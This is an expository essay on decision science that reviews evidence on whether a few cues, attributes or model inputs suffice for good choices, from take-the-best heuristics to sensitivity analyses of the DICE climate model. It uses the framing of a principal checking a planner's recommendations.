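Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013) describes three conditions under which a short rule must agree with a full weighted sum. For example, a full weighted sum might give four yes-or-no cues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

| Condition | First option | Second option | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
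| Dominance | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 13 and 9 |
| Cumulative dominance | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 10 and 5 |
| Noncompensatory weights | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 8 and 7 |

The top row is ordinary dominance, so the first option wins whatever the weights are.

In the middle row, each option has cues that the other lacks. But the running totals of the first option's cues are 1, 1, 2, 2 and those of the second are 0, 1, 1, 2, so the first option's total is never lower. This is called *cumulative dominance*, and it guarantees that the first option scores higher under any weights that fall from left to right. To choose between the two, a person needs to know only how the cues rank by weight.

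In the bottom row, the second option overtakes the first in the running totals, so the order of the weights is no longer enough to determine the winner. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first option wins because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Weights like these are *noncompensatory*, meaning that each one exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, and take-the-best then always chooses the same option as the full sum. With weights of 8, 7, 6 and 5, it would still choose the first option, although the second has the higher total, 18 to 8. The two methods can also disagree when cues are numerical, even if the weights are noncompensatory, because a lead of a tenth of a point on the first cue adds only 0.8 to the total, while a full point's lead on the second adds 4.

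Şimşek counted how often these conditions hold in 51 datasets from fields including medicine, sports and transportation. The figures are averages across datasets, and the first two rows include tied pairs.

| Share of pairs | Numerical cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| The first cue that differs gives the same answer as the full sum | 83% | 93% |

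Truly noncompensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1 percent of the fitted models had them. The first cue usually gave the right answer anyway, because the later cues tended to agree with it or were too weak to reverse it.

These counts show that short rules could succeed in most of the datasets, and Şimşek claims no more than that. The order of the cues came from the fitted model, so a person without the model would have to find a good order some other way. The full sum was right in only 79 percent of pairs with numerical cues and 74 percent with yes-or-no cues.

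Many of the pairs are also easy. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *“Take-the-Best” and other simple strategies*, work through every possible comparison with three yes-or-no cues. These cues give eight profiles and so 28 pairs, and in 19 of those pairs one profile dominates the other. Take-the-best gets eight of the other nine right even if the top cue weighs less than the other two combined. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore suggest comparing it with a stricter benchmark, a rule that picks the dominant option if there is one and otherwise guesses. When the data are noisy, take-the-best does not do much better than this rule.

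A planner that discarded every dominated option would remove these easy pairs. Knowing the order of importance would still be useful, as it was in McClelland's calculations, because cumulative dominance could settle some of the remaining pairs.

### Scarce data, noise and structure

Short rules can match full models for three different reasons, and a planner with far more data would remove only one of them completely.

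Scarce data can favor few-cue rules. A flexible model fitted to a small sample picks up accidental patterns as well as real ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complicated curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree four) best predicted the other temperatures. The few-cue rule take-the-best avoids some of these errors because it doesn't estimate how the cues depend on one another, which is hard to do reliably from a small sample. As the sample grows, the accidental patterns average out and this advantage disappears.

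Newer methods are already reducing it without collecting more cases. The developers of the model *TabPFN* trained it in advance on many artificial tables, so it starts on a new table with information about which patterns are likely. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), it outperforms boosted trees, long a standard choice for tabular data, on small datasets. In a comparison across 142 datasets, models of this type were strongest on small and medium-sized tables where the new cases resembled the old ones.

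Some shortages of data may be permanent, because a situation that has never occurred has no record of past cases. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a reasoner unsure how far to trust its evidence should stop after a few strong cues. In an experiment with seven language models, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, but caused no such drop on questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two most advanced models, so it may be weak evidence about stronger planners.

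Short rules can also match full models because nothing predicts the outcome well. The clearest example is the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. About 160 research groups received 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household was in material hardship. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in hardship, and about 5 percent for a measure of perseverance. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well.

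In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended this to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The best procedure explained 3 percent of the variation in the median outcome (R² = 0.03). Its median advantage in R² over a one-variable regression was 0.01. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, a combination of machine-learning methods explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in how long people lived.

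A short rule that ties with a full model at 3 percent is of little use as a forecast. But the principal can learn from this result that a planner who claims to know the answer from the same data is probably overconfident.

Different information might remove some of this noise, but more cases of the same kind would not. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. One reason was that important things happened to the children after the data were collected, which no analysis of those data could have foreseen. But some of what looks like noise comes from things the survey didn't measure. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a British study that had asked eleven-year-olds to write about their lives at 25,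 in essays that averaged about 250 words. Combined with genetic data and teachers' assessments, the essays explained 70 percent of the variation in cognitive ability and 38 percent of the variation in how far the children eventually went in education. A model with the kind of survey variables used in the Challenge did about as poorly as the Challenge's own models.

The 22 variables from teachers' assessments predicted roughly as well as the 2,000 or so from the essays, which is encouraging for a principal who wants a short rule. But most of the useful information in the essays came from the 1,536 numbers that a language model produced for each one. Those numbers have no names, so a principal could not use the best five as a checklist.

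The last reason is the structure of the problem, in which a few cues contain most of the available information. In Cantrell and colleagues' data, the best model explained 62 percent of the variation in the children's measured height at 15, and so did a regression with two variables, the child's sex and height at age nine. Scarce data can't explain the bail rule's success either, given 165,000 cases, though that success could reflect noise as well as structure. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) examined a standard collection of real classification problems and found that in most of them a few features provided most of the predictive information and the relationships were mainly linear.

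More data would not remove this kind of simplicity, although it might show the limits of a particular rule. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports that, across 30 datasets, a tree with fewer than six rules was right 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for a conventional tree more than forty times as large. The best tree or rule-based method was right 83.2 percent of the time, with about a quarter fewer errors than the small tree.

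How common such structure is depends on which problems are counted. For nearly all these datasets, people chose what they thought was worth measuring, and they had usually left out most of the useless variables before any model was fitted. In the image tasks that Jung and colleagues excluded, by contrast, a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a dog, and no list of five pixels would be enough, yet a large model can get the answer right by combining all of them. A planner that forecasts from cues like these could be very accurate, but the principal would have no short rule for checking it.

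## Simulated choices with attributes left out

Studies of choice test the claim more directly than studies of prediction. A forecaster can ignore a redundant cue and lose nothing, but someone who ignores an attribute when choosing leaves out part of what makes an option good or bad. The omission may still do little or no harm if it leads to the same choice or one nearly as good. Researchers measure the harm by simulating choices. They identify the best option using a full list of attributes, choose again with some attributes missing, and calculate the value lost.

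### Fifteen cities

F. H. Barron ran an early test of this kind in 1987, using 15 American cities from the *Places Rated Almanac*. The almanac rated each city on nine attributes, including climate, housing, crime and the arts (Fasolo, McClelland and Todd, 2005, *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*), and Barron weighted all nine equally. Few of the cities dominated any other, and most pairs of attributes correlated negatively.

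Barron measured the value lost as a share of the gap between the best option and the worst. In the hospital example, choosing Airfield instead of Station Road loses 5 of the 45 points between Station Road and Old Mill, or 11 percent. For the cities, choosing with fewer than nine attributes could increase the loss substantially. Barron and colleagues advised analysts to use a rough stand-in for an important attribute rather than leave it out.

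In 1999 Barron and B. E. Barrett repeated the analysis with unequal weights. Short lists that kept the most important attributes now did less harm, but the loss became negligible only when the list was almost complete.

### One attribute or five

These results count against the claim, but they come from a set of options whose attributes conflict unusually strongly. Fasolo and colleagues, including the McClelland who criticised equal weights, simulated choices among 21 options with six attributes under three conditions. In the first, the attributes agreed, with every pair correlated at 0.5. In the second, they conflicted, with every pair correlated at −0.11. The third used the correlations among the attributes of real digital cameras that a shopping website recommended in 2002. These averaged zero, but some were strongly positive and others strongly negative.

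The researchers ran each set 1,000 times with equal weights and 1,000 times with unequal weights, which came from a standard formula that turns a ranking into numbers. With six attributes, the unequal weights are about 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. The simulated shopper looked at the attributes in order of importance, stopped after one or more, and took the option with the highest score so far. The researchers called a choice reasonable if it lost less than 10 percent.

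One or two attributes were enough when the attributes agreed. When they conflicted but had unequal weights, the most important attribute alone was enough. When they conflicted and had equal weights, the shopper needed five of the six, and the same was true with the camera correlations.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives nearly the same results. Let r be the correlation between the score on the short list and the score on the full list. If both scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the option that wins on the short list provides, on average, a fraction r of the best possible gain over an average option. The worst option is usually about as far below average as the best is above it. The expected loss, as a share of the gap between best and worst, is therefore about (1 − r)/2. These are the calculated losses:

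| Attributes used | Agreeing, equal weights | Conflicting, unequal weights | Conflicting, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 29% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | under 1% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | under 1% | 9% |

A 10 percent allowance is also more generous than it sounds. Under the formula, picking an option at random loses 50 percent, so a shopper who loses 10 percent has given up a fifth of the possible improvement over a random pick. This may be part of why Barron and Barrett were less encouraging about unequal weights. One attribute is enough to keep the loss to about 10 percent, but reducing it to 2 percent takes three.

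The single attribute also has to be the most important one. With the same unequal weights and conflicting attributes, choosing by the second most important attribute alone would lose about 32 percent, and choosing by the least important would be worse than choosing at random.

Fasolo and colleagues also counted how many options remained undominated as the shopper looked at more attributes. With one attribute, there was a single undominated option, so the choice was obvious. With all six, about 7 of the 21 options were undominated when the attributes agreed and about 20 when they conflicted. They present this as a benefit of short attribute lists, since fewer undominated options should make choosing less stressful. It is also a reason for a principal to be cautious, because a summary with only one or two attributes will make almost any decision look easy, including one in which the missing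 attributes would have changed the choice.

### Where simple rules pick the winner

Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia used a stricter test, which was how often a simple rule finds the very best option. Their mathematics covers both cues that predict an outcome and attributes that contribute to an option's value. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, worked out when one cue should beat an equally weighted average of several. Suppose there are k cues, the average correlation between a cue and the outcome is v, and the average correlation between two cues is p. The equally weighted average then correlates with the outcome at

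v × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)p))

A single cue does better if its own correlation is higher than this. For example, suppose three cues correlate with the outcome at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If the cues are unrelated to one another, their average correlates with the outcome at 0.81, well above the best cue. If each pair of cues correlates at 0.5, the average correlates with the outcome at only 0.57, slightly below the best cue, because the weaker cues mostly repeat what the best one already shows but count just as much in the average.

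*Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) extended the analysis to choices among two, three or four options. It compared eleven rules in 20 simulated environments to find where each one works. The table shows how often three of the rules selected the best of three options in the most predictable environment of each type. Guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time.

| Environment | Best single cue | Equal weights | Regression |
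|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cues, uncorrelated | 71% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 cues, correlated at 0.5 | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| 5 cues, correlated at 0.1 | 62% | 74% | 79% |
| 5 cues, correlated at 0.6 | 70% | 53% | 71% |

The single-cue rule nearly matched regression when the five cues overlapped, but did much worse when they were nearly independent. The best cue was also weaker in the environment with nearly independent cues, correlating at 0.6 with the outcome instead of 0.8. In the noisiest environments, the choice of rule mattered much less, and all three rules succeeded between 41 and 52 percent of the time. The single-cue rule had some advantage because the researchers specified which cue was best.

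Similar differences appeared in real data. With four options, choosing by the best single cue identified the golfer with the highest earnings 73 percent of the time, slightly more often than weighting the cues equally. For economics PhD programmes, equal weighting identified the top-ranked one 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the single cue.

Every rule became less accurate as the number of options grew. On a set of digital cameras, the single cue's success rate fell from 72 percent with two options to 59 percent with four. The decline is partly due to the scoring, which counts any choice but the best as a complete miss, even one that is almost as good. Hogarth and Karelaia acknowledge this limit and say their results would change if the options were not a random sample. None of their 20 environments had cues that conflicted on average, so their results don't cover the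 options a principal would get from a planner that had already discarded the dominated ones.

### Leaving out the wrong attributes

All these simulations start from a complete, known list of attributes. Those with unequal weights also assume that people drop the least important attributes first. Real omissions may not follow that order, since the objectives people forgot in experiments by Bond and colleagues were almost as important as the ones they listed. The researchers saw the same pattern at a large high-tech company, where one of them had asked 12 executives individually for their objectives.

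In the simulation with conflicting attributes and unequal weights, using only the most important attribute loses about 10 percent. By the same formula, using only the other five loses about 31 percent. A briefing that covered five of the six things the principal cares about could therefore lead to a much worse choice than one that covered only the most important.

Six attributes is also a short list compared with those in some real analyses. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) describes a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 possible systems on 134 attributes. If those attributes were uncorrelated and had equal weights, a score based on any five would correlate only 0.19 with the full value. Reaching 0.8, which corresponds to a 10 percent loss, would take 86 attributes. Real weights are probably much less even, which would make a short list more accurate, but a simulation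 with six attributes can't show by how much.

Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, avoided some of this artificiality by removing objectives from actual analyses in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They found that the harm was "highly variable" and depended mainly on how the attributes correlated, how steeply the weights fell, and how closely the options competed. So to tell whether a summary that omits some objectives will mislead, one has to examine the particular options and weights.

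### Searching through more options

A stronger planner could search far more options than the 15 cities or 21 cameras in these simulations. None of the studies tests this, but the formula for normally distributed scores gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose the principal's short score correlates 0.9 with full value and −0.5 with one omitted attribute, and the planner presents the option with the highest short score. Both correlations can hold if, for example, value is a weighted sum of the short score and that attribute, with about 30 percent of the weight on the attribute.

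The figures below are averages, in standard deviations from the average option.

| Options searched | Best full value available | Full value of the chosen option | Shortfall | Omitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 | −0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 | −1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 | −2.43 |

The principal gets 90 percent of the attainable gain no matter how many options the planner searches. Barron's measure of loss would stay at 5 percent in every row, even though the absolute shortfall more than triples. The longer search is still well worth doing, because the chosen option improves from 1.38 to 4.38. If value is additive, a short score this good remains a useful instruction even for a planner that considers a million plans.

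As the number of options grows, the chosen plan does steadily worse on the omitted attribute, as one would expect when a planner optimizes an incomplete objective. With ten options, its expected score on that attribute is at about the 20th percentile of all plans. With a million options, it is below the 1st percentile.

The case for accepting such a plan depends on the additive assumption that enough gains elsewhere can make up for any loss. If the omitted attribute were the risk of flooding nearby houses, a health authority might reject any site in the worst 1 percent, however short the ambulance journey. The calculation also assumes that the correlation of 0.9 holds among the most extreme plans, where the principal is unlikely to have checked it. A short score's success in choosing among ten ordinary sites would be weak evidence for either assumption.

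## Sensitivity analyses of decision models

The simulations of left-out attributes took every option's scores as given. In a real decision, the scores are forecasts that depend on facts the principal never sees. The Airfield site's "4 years", for example, depends on several hundred facts about drains and permits. Analysts often put estimates of such facts into a *decision model*, a formula or computer program that calculates a value for each option. *Sensitivity analysis* is the study of which estimates, or *inputs*, the result depends on. If it depends on only a few, a principal could check those and leave the rest to the planner.

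### A scanner to buy or lease

Suppose a hospital needs a scanner for the next ten years and can buy or lease one. The lease costs $400,000 a year and includes maintenance. Five inputs are uncertain. To keep the arithmetic simple, each is equally likely to be low or high, independently of the others, and money has the same value in every year.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Value of buying, from low to high |
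|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | $1.0m to $6.0m |
| Yearly maintenance, if bought | $50,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | $4.5m to $2.5m |
| Income per scan | $230 | $250 | $270 | $2.7m to $4.3m |
| Yearly staff cost | $250,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 | $4.0m to $3.0m |
| Purchase price | $1.8m | $2.0m | $2.2m | $3.7m to $3.3m |

With every input at its middle value, the scanner brings in $1 million a year. Buying is then worth 10 × ($1,000,000 − $300,000 − $150,000) − $2,000,000, or $3.5 million. Leasing is worth 10 × ($1,000,000 − $300,000 − $400,000), or $3.0 million. The last column of the table changes one input at a time and keeps the other four in the middle. A *tornado diagram* draws these ranges as bars, with the longest at the top:

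```
                 $1m       $2m       $3m       $4m       $5m       $6m
Scans            ██████████████████████████████████████████████████
Maintenance                     ████████████████████
Income per scan                   ████████████████
Staff                                ██████████
Purchase price                          ████
```

The number of scans has by far the longest bar, but it doesn't affect the choice, because a scan earns the same income on a leased machine as on a bought one. Income per scan and staff costs cancel out in the same way. Buying is better if the purchase price plus ten years of maintenance is less than the $4 million cost of the lease. High maintenance costs raise that total to $4.5 million, which makes leasing better by $500,000, while a high purchase price alone raises it only to $3.7 million, so buying is still better.

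Two measures make this contrast exact. A *Sobol index* is the share of the variance in a result that comes from one input. If Y is the result and X is the input, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the average result as X changes, where the average is taken over all the other inputs. The total index also includes X's *interactions*, which are effects of X that depend on the values of other inputs.

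The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is how much better the principal would do, on average, by learning an input's true value before choosing. Without further information, the hospital buys and expects $3.5 million. If it learned the maintenance cost first, it would buy when the cost was low and expect $4.5 million, or lease when the cost was high and expect $3.0 million. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is $3.75 million and the EVPI is $250,000.

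| Input | First-order index | Total index | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 76.0% | 76.5% | $0 |
| Yearly maintenance | 12.2% | 12.2% | $250,000 |
| Income per scan | 7.8% | 8.3% | $0 |
| Yearly staff cost | 3.0% | 3.0% | $0 |
| Purchase price | 0.5% | 0.5% | $0 |

The number of scans accounts for three quarters of the variance, yet a perfect forecast of it would be worthless for this choice. Learning all five inputs would be worth $250,000, the same as learning maintenance alone, so the hospital only needs to investigate maintenance. These results depend on the available options as well as the model. If the hospital could also buy a smaller, cheaper scanner, the number of scans might matter a great deal.

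### Information value in real decisions

*Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) recommends EVPI as a measure of sensitivity for medical decisions, because the usual measures track only how likely a decision is to change. An input with an even chance of reversing the choice hardly matters if the two treatments are almost equally good.

*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) reanalysed a published model for treating cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. The best treatment in the model was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected survival of 108 quality-adjusted weeks (weeks in poor health count for less). The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen assigned probability distributions to ten inputs, based on the ranges and comments in the original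 article, and simulated the decision. Perfect knowledge of any one of the original five would have increased expected survival by less than 1.2 percent, or about nine quality-adjusted days. The most valuable input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among those five.

Knowing every input perfectly was worth about six weeks. Nearly 60 percent of that came from two inputs, the one the analysts had missed and the quality of life after radiation. Felli and Hazen report that ordinary sensitivity analyses typically make decisions look more sensitive than they are. These findings support the claim that few facts matter, but they also show that experienced analysts can misidentify which ones do.

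The consultant Douglas Hubbard reports a similar problem in *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), which draws on more than 80 major decision analyses in fields from pharmaceuticals to military logistics. When his firm calculated the value of information, it found that clients had almost never been measuring what they needed to measure. A discussion of his book *How to Measure Anything* quotes the finding that clients usually spent the most time on variables with little or no information value. Hubbard sells this kind of analysis, and his article doesn't report how many inputs mattered in a typical case. But if the pattern is real, a principal who asks a planner about whatever seems most important will often ask about the wrong things.

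### The discount rate and the climate

The most closely examined example in public policy is *DICE*, a model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus. Analysts use it to estimate the best tax on carbon emissions and the *social cost of carbon*, which is the harm from emitting one more ton.

Much of the argument about DICE concerns the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the value of future gains and losses. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2006, used about 1.4 percent and Nordhaus about 5 percent. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $250,000 today at the first rate and $7,600 at the second. Economists often calculate the rate with the Ramsey equation:

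r = ρ + αg

Here ρ is the preference for having things sooner, g is the growth of consumption per person, and α measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Choosing a discount rate is therefore partly a judgment about how much to sacrifice for people who will probably be richer. A principal can understand that judgment without knowing any climate science.

Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, varied all 51 inputs of the 2007 version of DICE at once, each by up to 10 percent either way, and ran the model 10,000 times. They ranked the inputs by how much fixing each one shifted the whole distribution of a result. Here are the ranks of five inputs:

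| Input | Total welfare | Social cost of carbon | Carbon tax in 2015 | Emissions in 2105 | Temperature in 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, from the Ramsey equation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| How steeply damage rises with temperature | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Climate sensitivity (warming if carbon dioxide doubles) | 14 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| How strongly output depends on capital | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
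| Initial productivity | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Only eight of the 51 inputs rank in the top three for any of these five results. The carbon tax is the result closest to an actual decision, and its five leading inputs are the five in the table. Three of them are the discount rate, damage and climate sensitivity, as the usual account of the debate would suggest. The other two are facts about the economy that get much less attention.

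Nordhaus had chosen in advance to study eight inputs that earlier work suggested were important, but none of them ranked first for any result. Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, likewise found that expert assessments of DICE had misclassified important inputs and interactions.

### Changing several inputs at once

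A tornado diagram doesn't show what happens when several inputs are high or low together. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how serious this limitation is. If each input runs from −1 to 1, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square and those of three fill a cube. Tests that start at the center and change one input at a time are never more than a distance of 1 away, so they all fall inside the largest circle that fits in the square, or the largest ball that fits in the cube. The circle fills 79 percent of the square and the ball fills 52 percent of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent figure is only 0.25 percent, so changing one input at a time leaves 99.75 percent of the combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016).

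Measuring the effect of each input alone can miss how much the inputs matter together. In an extreme case, the result is the product of two inputs that each run from −1 to 1. If both start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero, so both bars in the tornado diagram have no length. The first-order Sobol indices are also zero, but each input has a total index of 100 percent because all the variation in the result comes from their interaction.

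Changing inputs one at a time is enough if their effects are additive, because the effect of changing several is then the sum of the separate effects. The scanner model is nearly additive. Its only interaction, between the number of scans and the income from each, accounts for half a percent of the variance. A tornado diagram is a fair summary of such a model, but an analyst has to change inputs together at least once to find out whether a model is additive.

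In DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. When Anderson and colleagues used Nordhaus's eight inputs, interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions in 2105. This is partly because damage in DICE depends on temperature raised to a power. Raising that power from 2 to 3 doubles the damage at 2 degrees of warming and quadruples it at 4 degrees, so the importance of the power depends on how much the planet warms.

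Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, used more than 8 million combinations of values for 31 inputs to measure how much of the variance in the model's results each input explained. Under a policy of doing little about emissions, the exponent in the damage formula explained 11 percent of the variance in total costs on its own and 59 percent when its interactions with other inputs were included. For climate sensitivity, the figures were 8 and 46 percent. The individual effects of the six inputs that Reed singles out added up to only about a third of the variance.

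The leading inputs also changed with the policy. Under a plan to limit warming to 2 degrees, the savings rate by itself explained 34 percent of the variance, up from 6 percent under the do-little policy. The initial price of a technology to replace fossil fuels also became important. So a principal comparing the two policies would need to know the leading inputs for both.

These interactions make the claim harder to use but don't refute it. The same few inputs can still rank highest after interactions are counted, as damage and climate sensitivity did for the do-little policy. But the principal can't settle them one by one, because how much climate sensitivity matters depends on the damage formula. Reed's indices also measure effects on costs, not on the choice of policy, so some of the leading inputs may be like the number of scans, which affected the value of both options equally.

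### Sloppy models

Sometimes a result depends on a few combinations of inputs even though no short list of individual inputs is enough to determine it. The scanner choice depends only on the sum of the purchase price and maintenance costs, so a hospital that knew this total would not need the separate figures. Knowing only the purchase price would still leave it unsure what to do.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found a much more complicated version of this in 17 models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, each with about ten to more than two hundred inputs. They divided small changes to each model's inputs into independent directions, each a particular mixture of inputs. A step of size d in a given direction produces a mean squared change in output proportional to λd², where λ measures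 the model's sensitivity in that direction. They call directions with a large λ "stiff" and those with a small λ "sloppy".

In all but one of the models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest, so a step in the sloppiest direction had to be over a thousand times as long as a step in the stiffest to have the same effect. The values of λ declined fairly evenly, with no gap between the important directions and the unimportant ones. The number of directions that matter therefore depends on the total number, and the wide range alone doesn't establish that a few dominate. Suppose each λ is the same fraction of the one before, the smallest is a millionth of the largest, and every input varies independently by the same small percentage. With ten directions, the first two account for 95 percent of the average squared change. With fifty, the first ten account for 94 percent.

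The stiff directions also involved almost all the inputs. One model, of how cells respond to growth signals, has 48 inputs. After its developers fitted it to 68 data points, every input was still uncertain by a factor of more than 50. The model nevertheless made precise predictions, some of which experiments confirmed, because the data had fixed the few combinations of inputs that mattered. Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered measuring the inputs directly instead. For one prediction that involved 24 inputs, scientists would have to measure all 24 to within about 25 percent. Leaving any one of about 18 of them uncertain by a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless.

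In a model like this, a principal could not check a planner's forecast by verifying the five most important inputs, because the few quantities that control the result are mixtures of dozens of inputs and may have no name or obvious meaning. It is less clear how common such models are outside biology, although the researchers mention the same pattern in models of the forces between atoms. They add that experiments designed to measure each input separately would not produce this pattern.

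### Ranges and missing inputs

No survey seems to have counted the influential inputs in a large, representative collection of decision models. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, a 2025 study of water models, examined whether modellers do a formal sensitivity analysis at all. Only a third of the papers in its sample mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in their abstracts.

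The number of inputs that count as influential also depends on the cutoff. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses three common cutoffs of 1, 5 and 10 percent for the total Sobol index. The scanner model has four influential inputs at the 1 percent cutoff, three at 5 percent and two at 10 percent, although only one input could change the choice by itself.

The choice of method may matter less than the choice of cutoff. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) found that several methods ranked inputs in much the same order. The range that the analyst gave each input mattered especially. If the hospital's analyst had put yearly maintenance between $130,000 and $170,000, the bar for maintenance would have shrunk from $2 million to $400,000, and its information value would have fallen to zero. No single input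 would then have appeared able to change the choice. If maintenance actually cost $250,000 a year, the hospital would have bought the scanner and lost $500,000.

Experts can get the ranges of model inputs badly wrong. Saltelli mentions new evidence that one input to the safety model for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository might be 10,000 times higher than assumed.

A sensitivity analysis cannot measure how much a result depends on an input the modeller left out, because it never varies that input. The 2007 version of DICE has a term that would make damage rise in direct proportion to temperature, but Nordhaus set it to zero. Anderson and colleagues varied each input by a percentage of its standard value, and 10 percent of zero is zero. The term therefore tied for last place on every result, but that ranking is not evidence about whether real damage rises this way. More often the missing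 term isn't in the program at all. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the economist Martin Weitzman proposed adding a much steeper term to the damage formula, so that 6 degrees of warming would destroy half of economic output. No analysis of the standard formula could have shown how much depends on whether Weitzman is right.

Short lists of influential inputs can also result from treating other inputs as certain. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024), for example, treats only five quantities as uncertain in a later version of DICE, including climate sensitivity and the damage coefficient. If two of the five turned out to dominate, much of the narrowing would still have happened when the five were chosen, before anyone ran the model, as it had with the datasets in the prediction contests.

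Analysts can look for missing inputs by comparing models that different people built. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) estimates the social cost of carbon at $84 a ton, using a version of DICE and a discount rate of 2.5 percent. At the same rate, another team with a different model and damage formula got $118, 40 percent more. Varying the inputs of either model would not have explained this gap. Agreement would have been only modest reassurance, since economists borrow from one another and could all have left out the same input.

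A principal can also compare a model's forecasts with what happens. Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend testing predictions that the model makes with little uncertainty and that are easy to check by experiment. If such a prediction fails, something is wrong with the model, even if nobody yet knows which input is missing. This test is practical for cells in a dish and for a scanner's first-year repair bills. It is far less useful for damage from 6 degrees of warming, because the decision would be long past before anyone could observe the result.

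## Three public decisions analysed with explicit criteria

Sensitivity analysis shows how a forecast depends on its inputs, but a principal who has the forecasts still has to choose. Applied decision analysts have sometimes recorded which considerations decided that choice. Their best-known cases include decisions about a police force's bullets, an airport and a nuclear waste repository.

### Bullets for the Denver police

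In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it was no different from an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet and would cause far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

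As Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and the ballistics experts what each bullet does. The policymakers cared about three attributes: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. In the experts' ratings, injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, because both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound, so the three attributes reduced to one tradeoff between stopping effectiveness and harm.

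The experts rated 80 bullets. Dawes counts eight on the Pareto frontier, while McClelland counts only three that an additive value model could ever choose. Both counts can be right. McClelland rescaled the two attributes to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best score, and found which bullet wins at each weight:

| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Winner's score for stopping effectiveness | Winner's score for avoiding injury |
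|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

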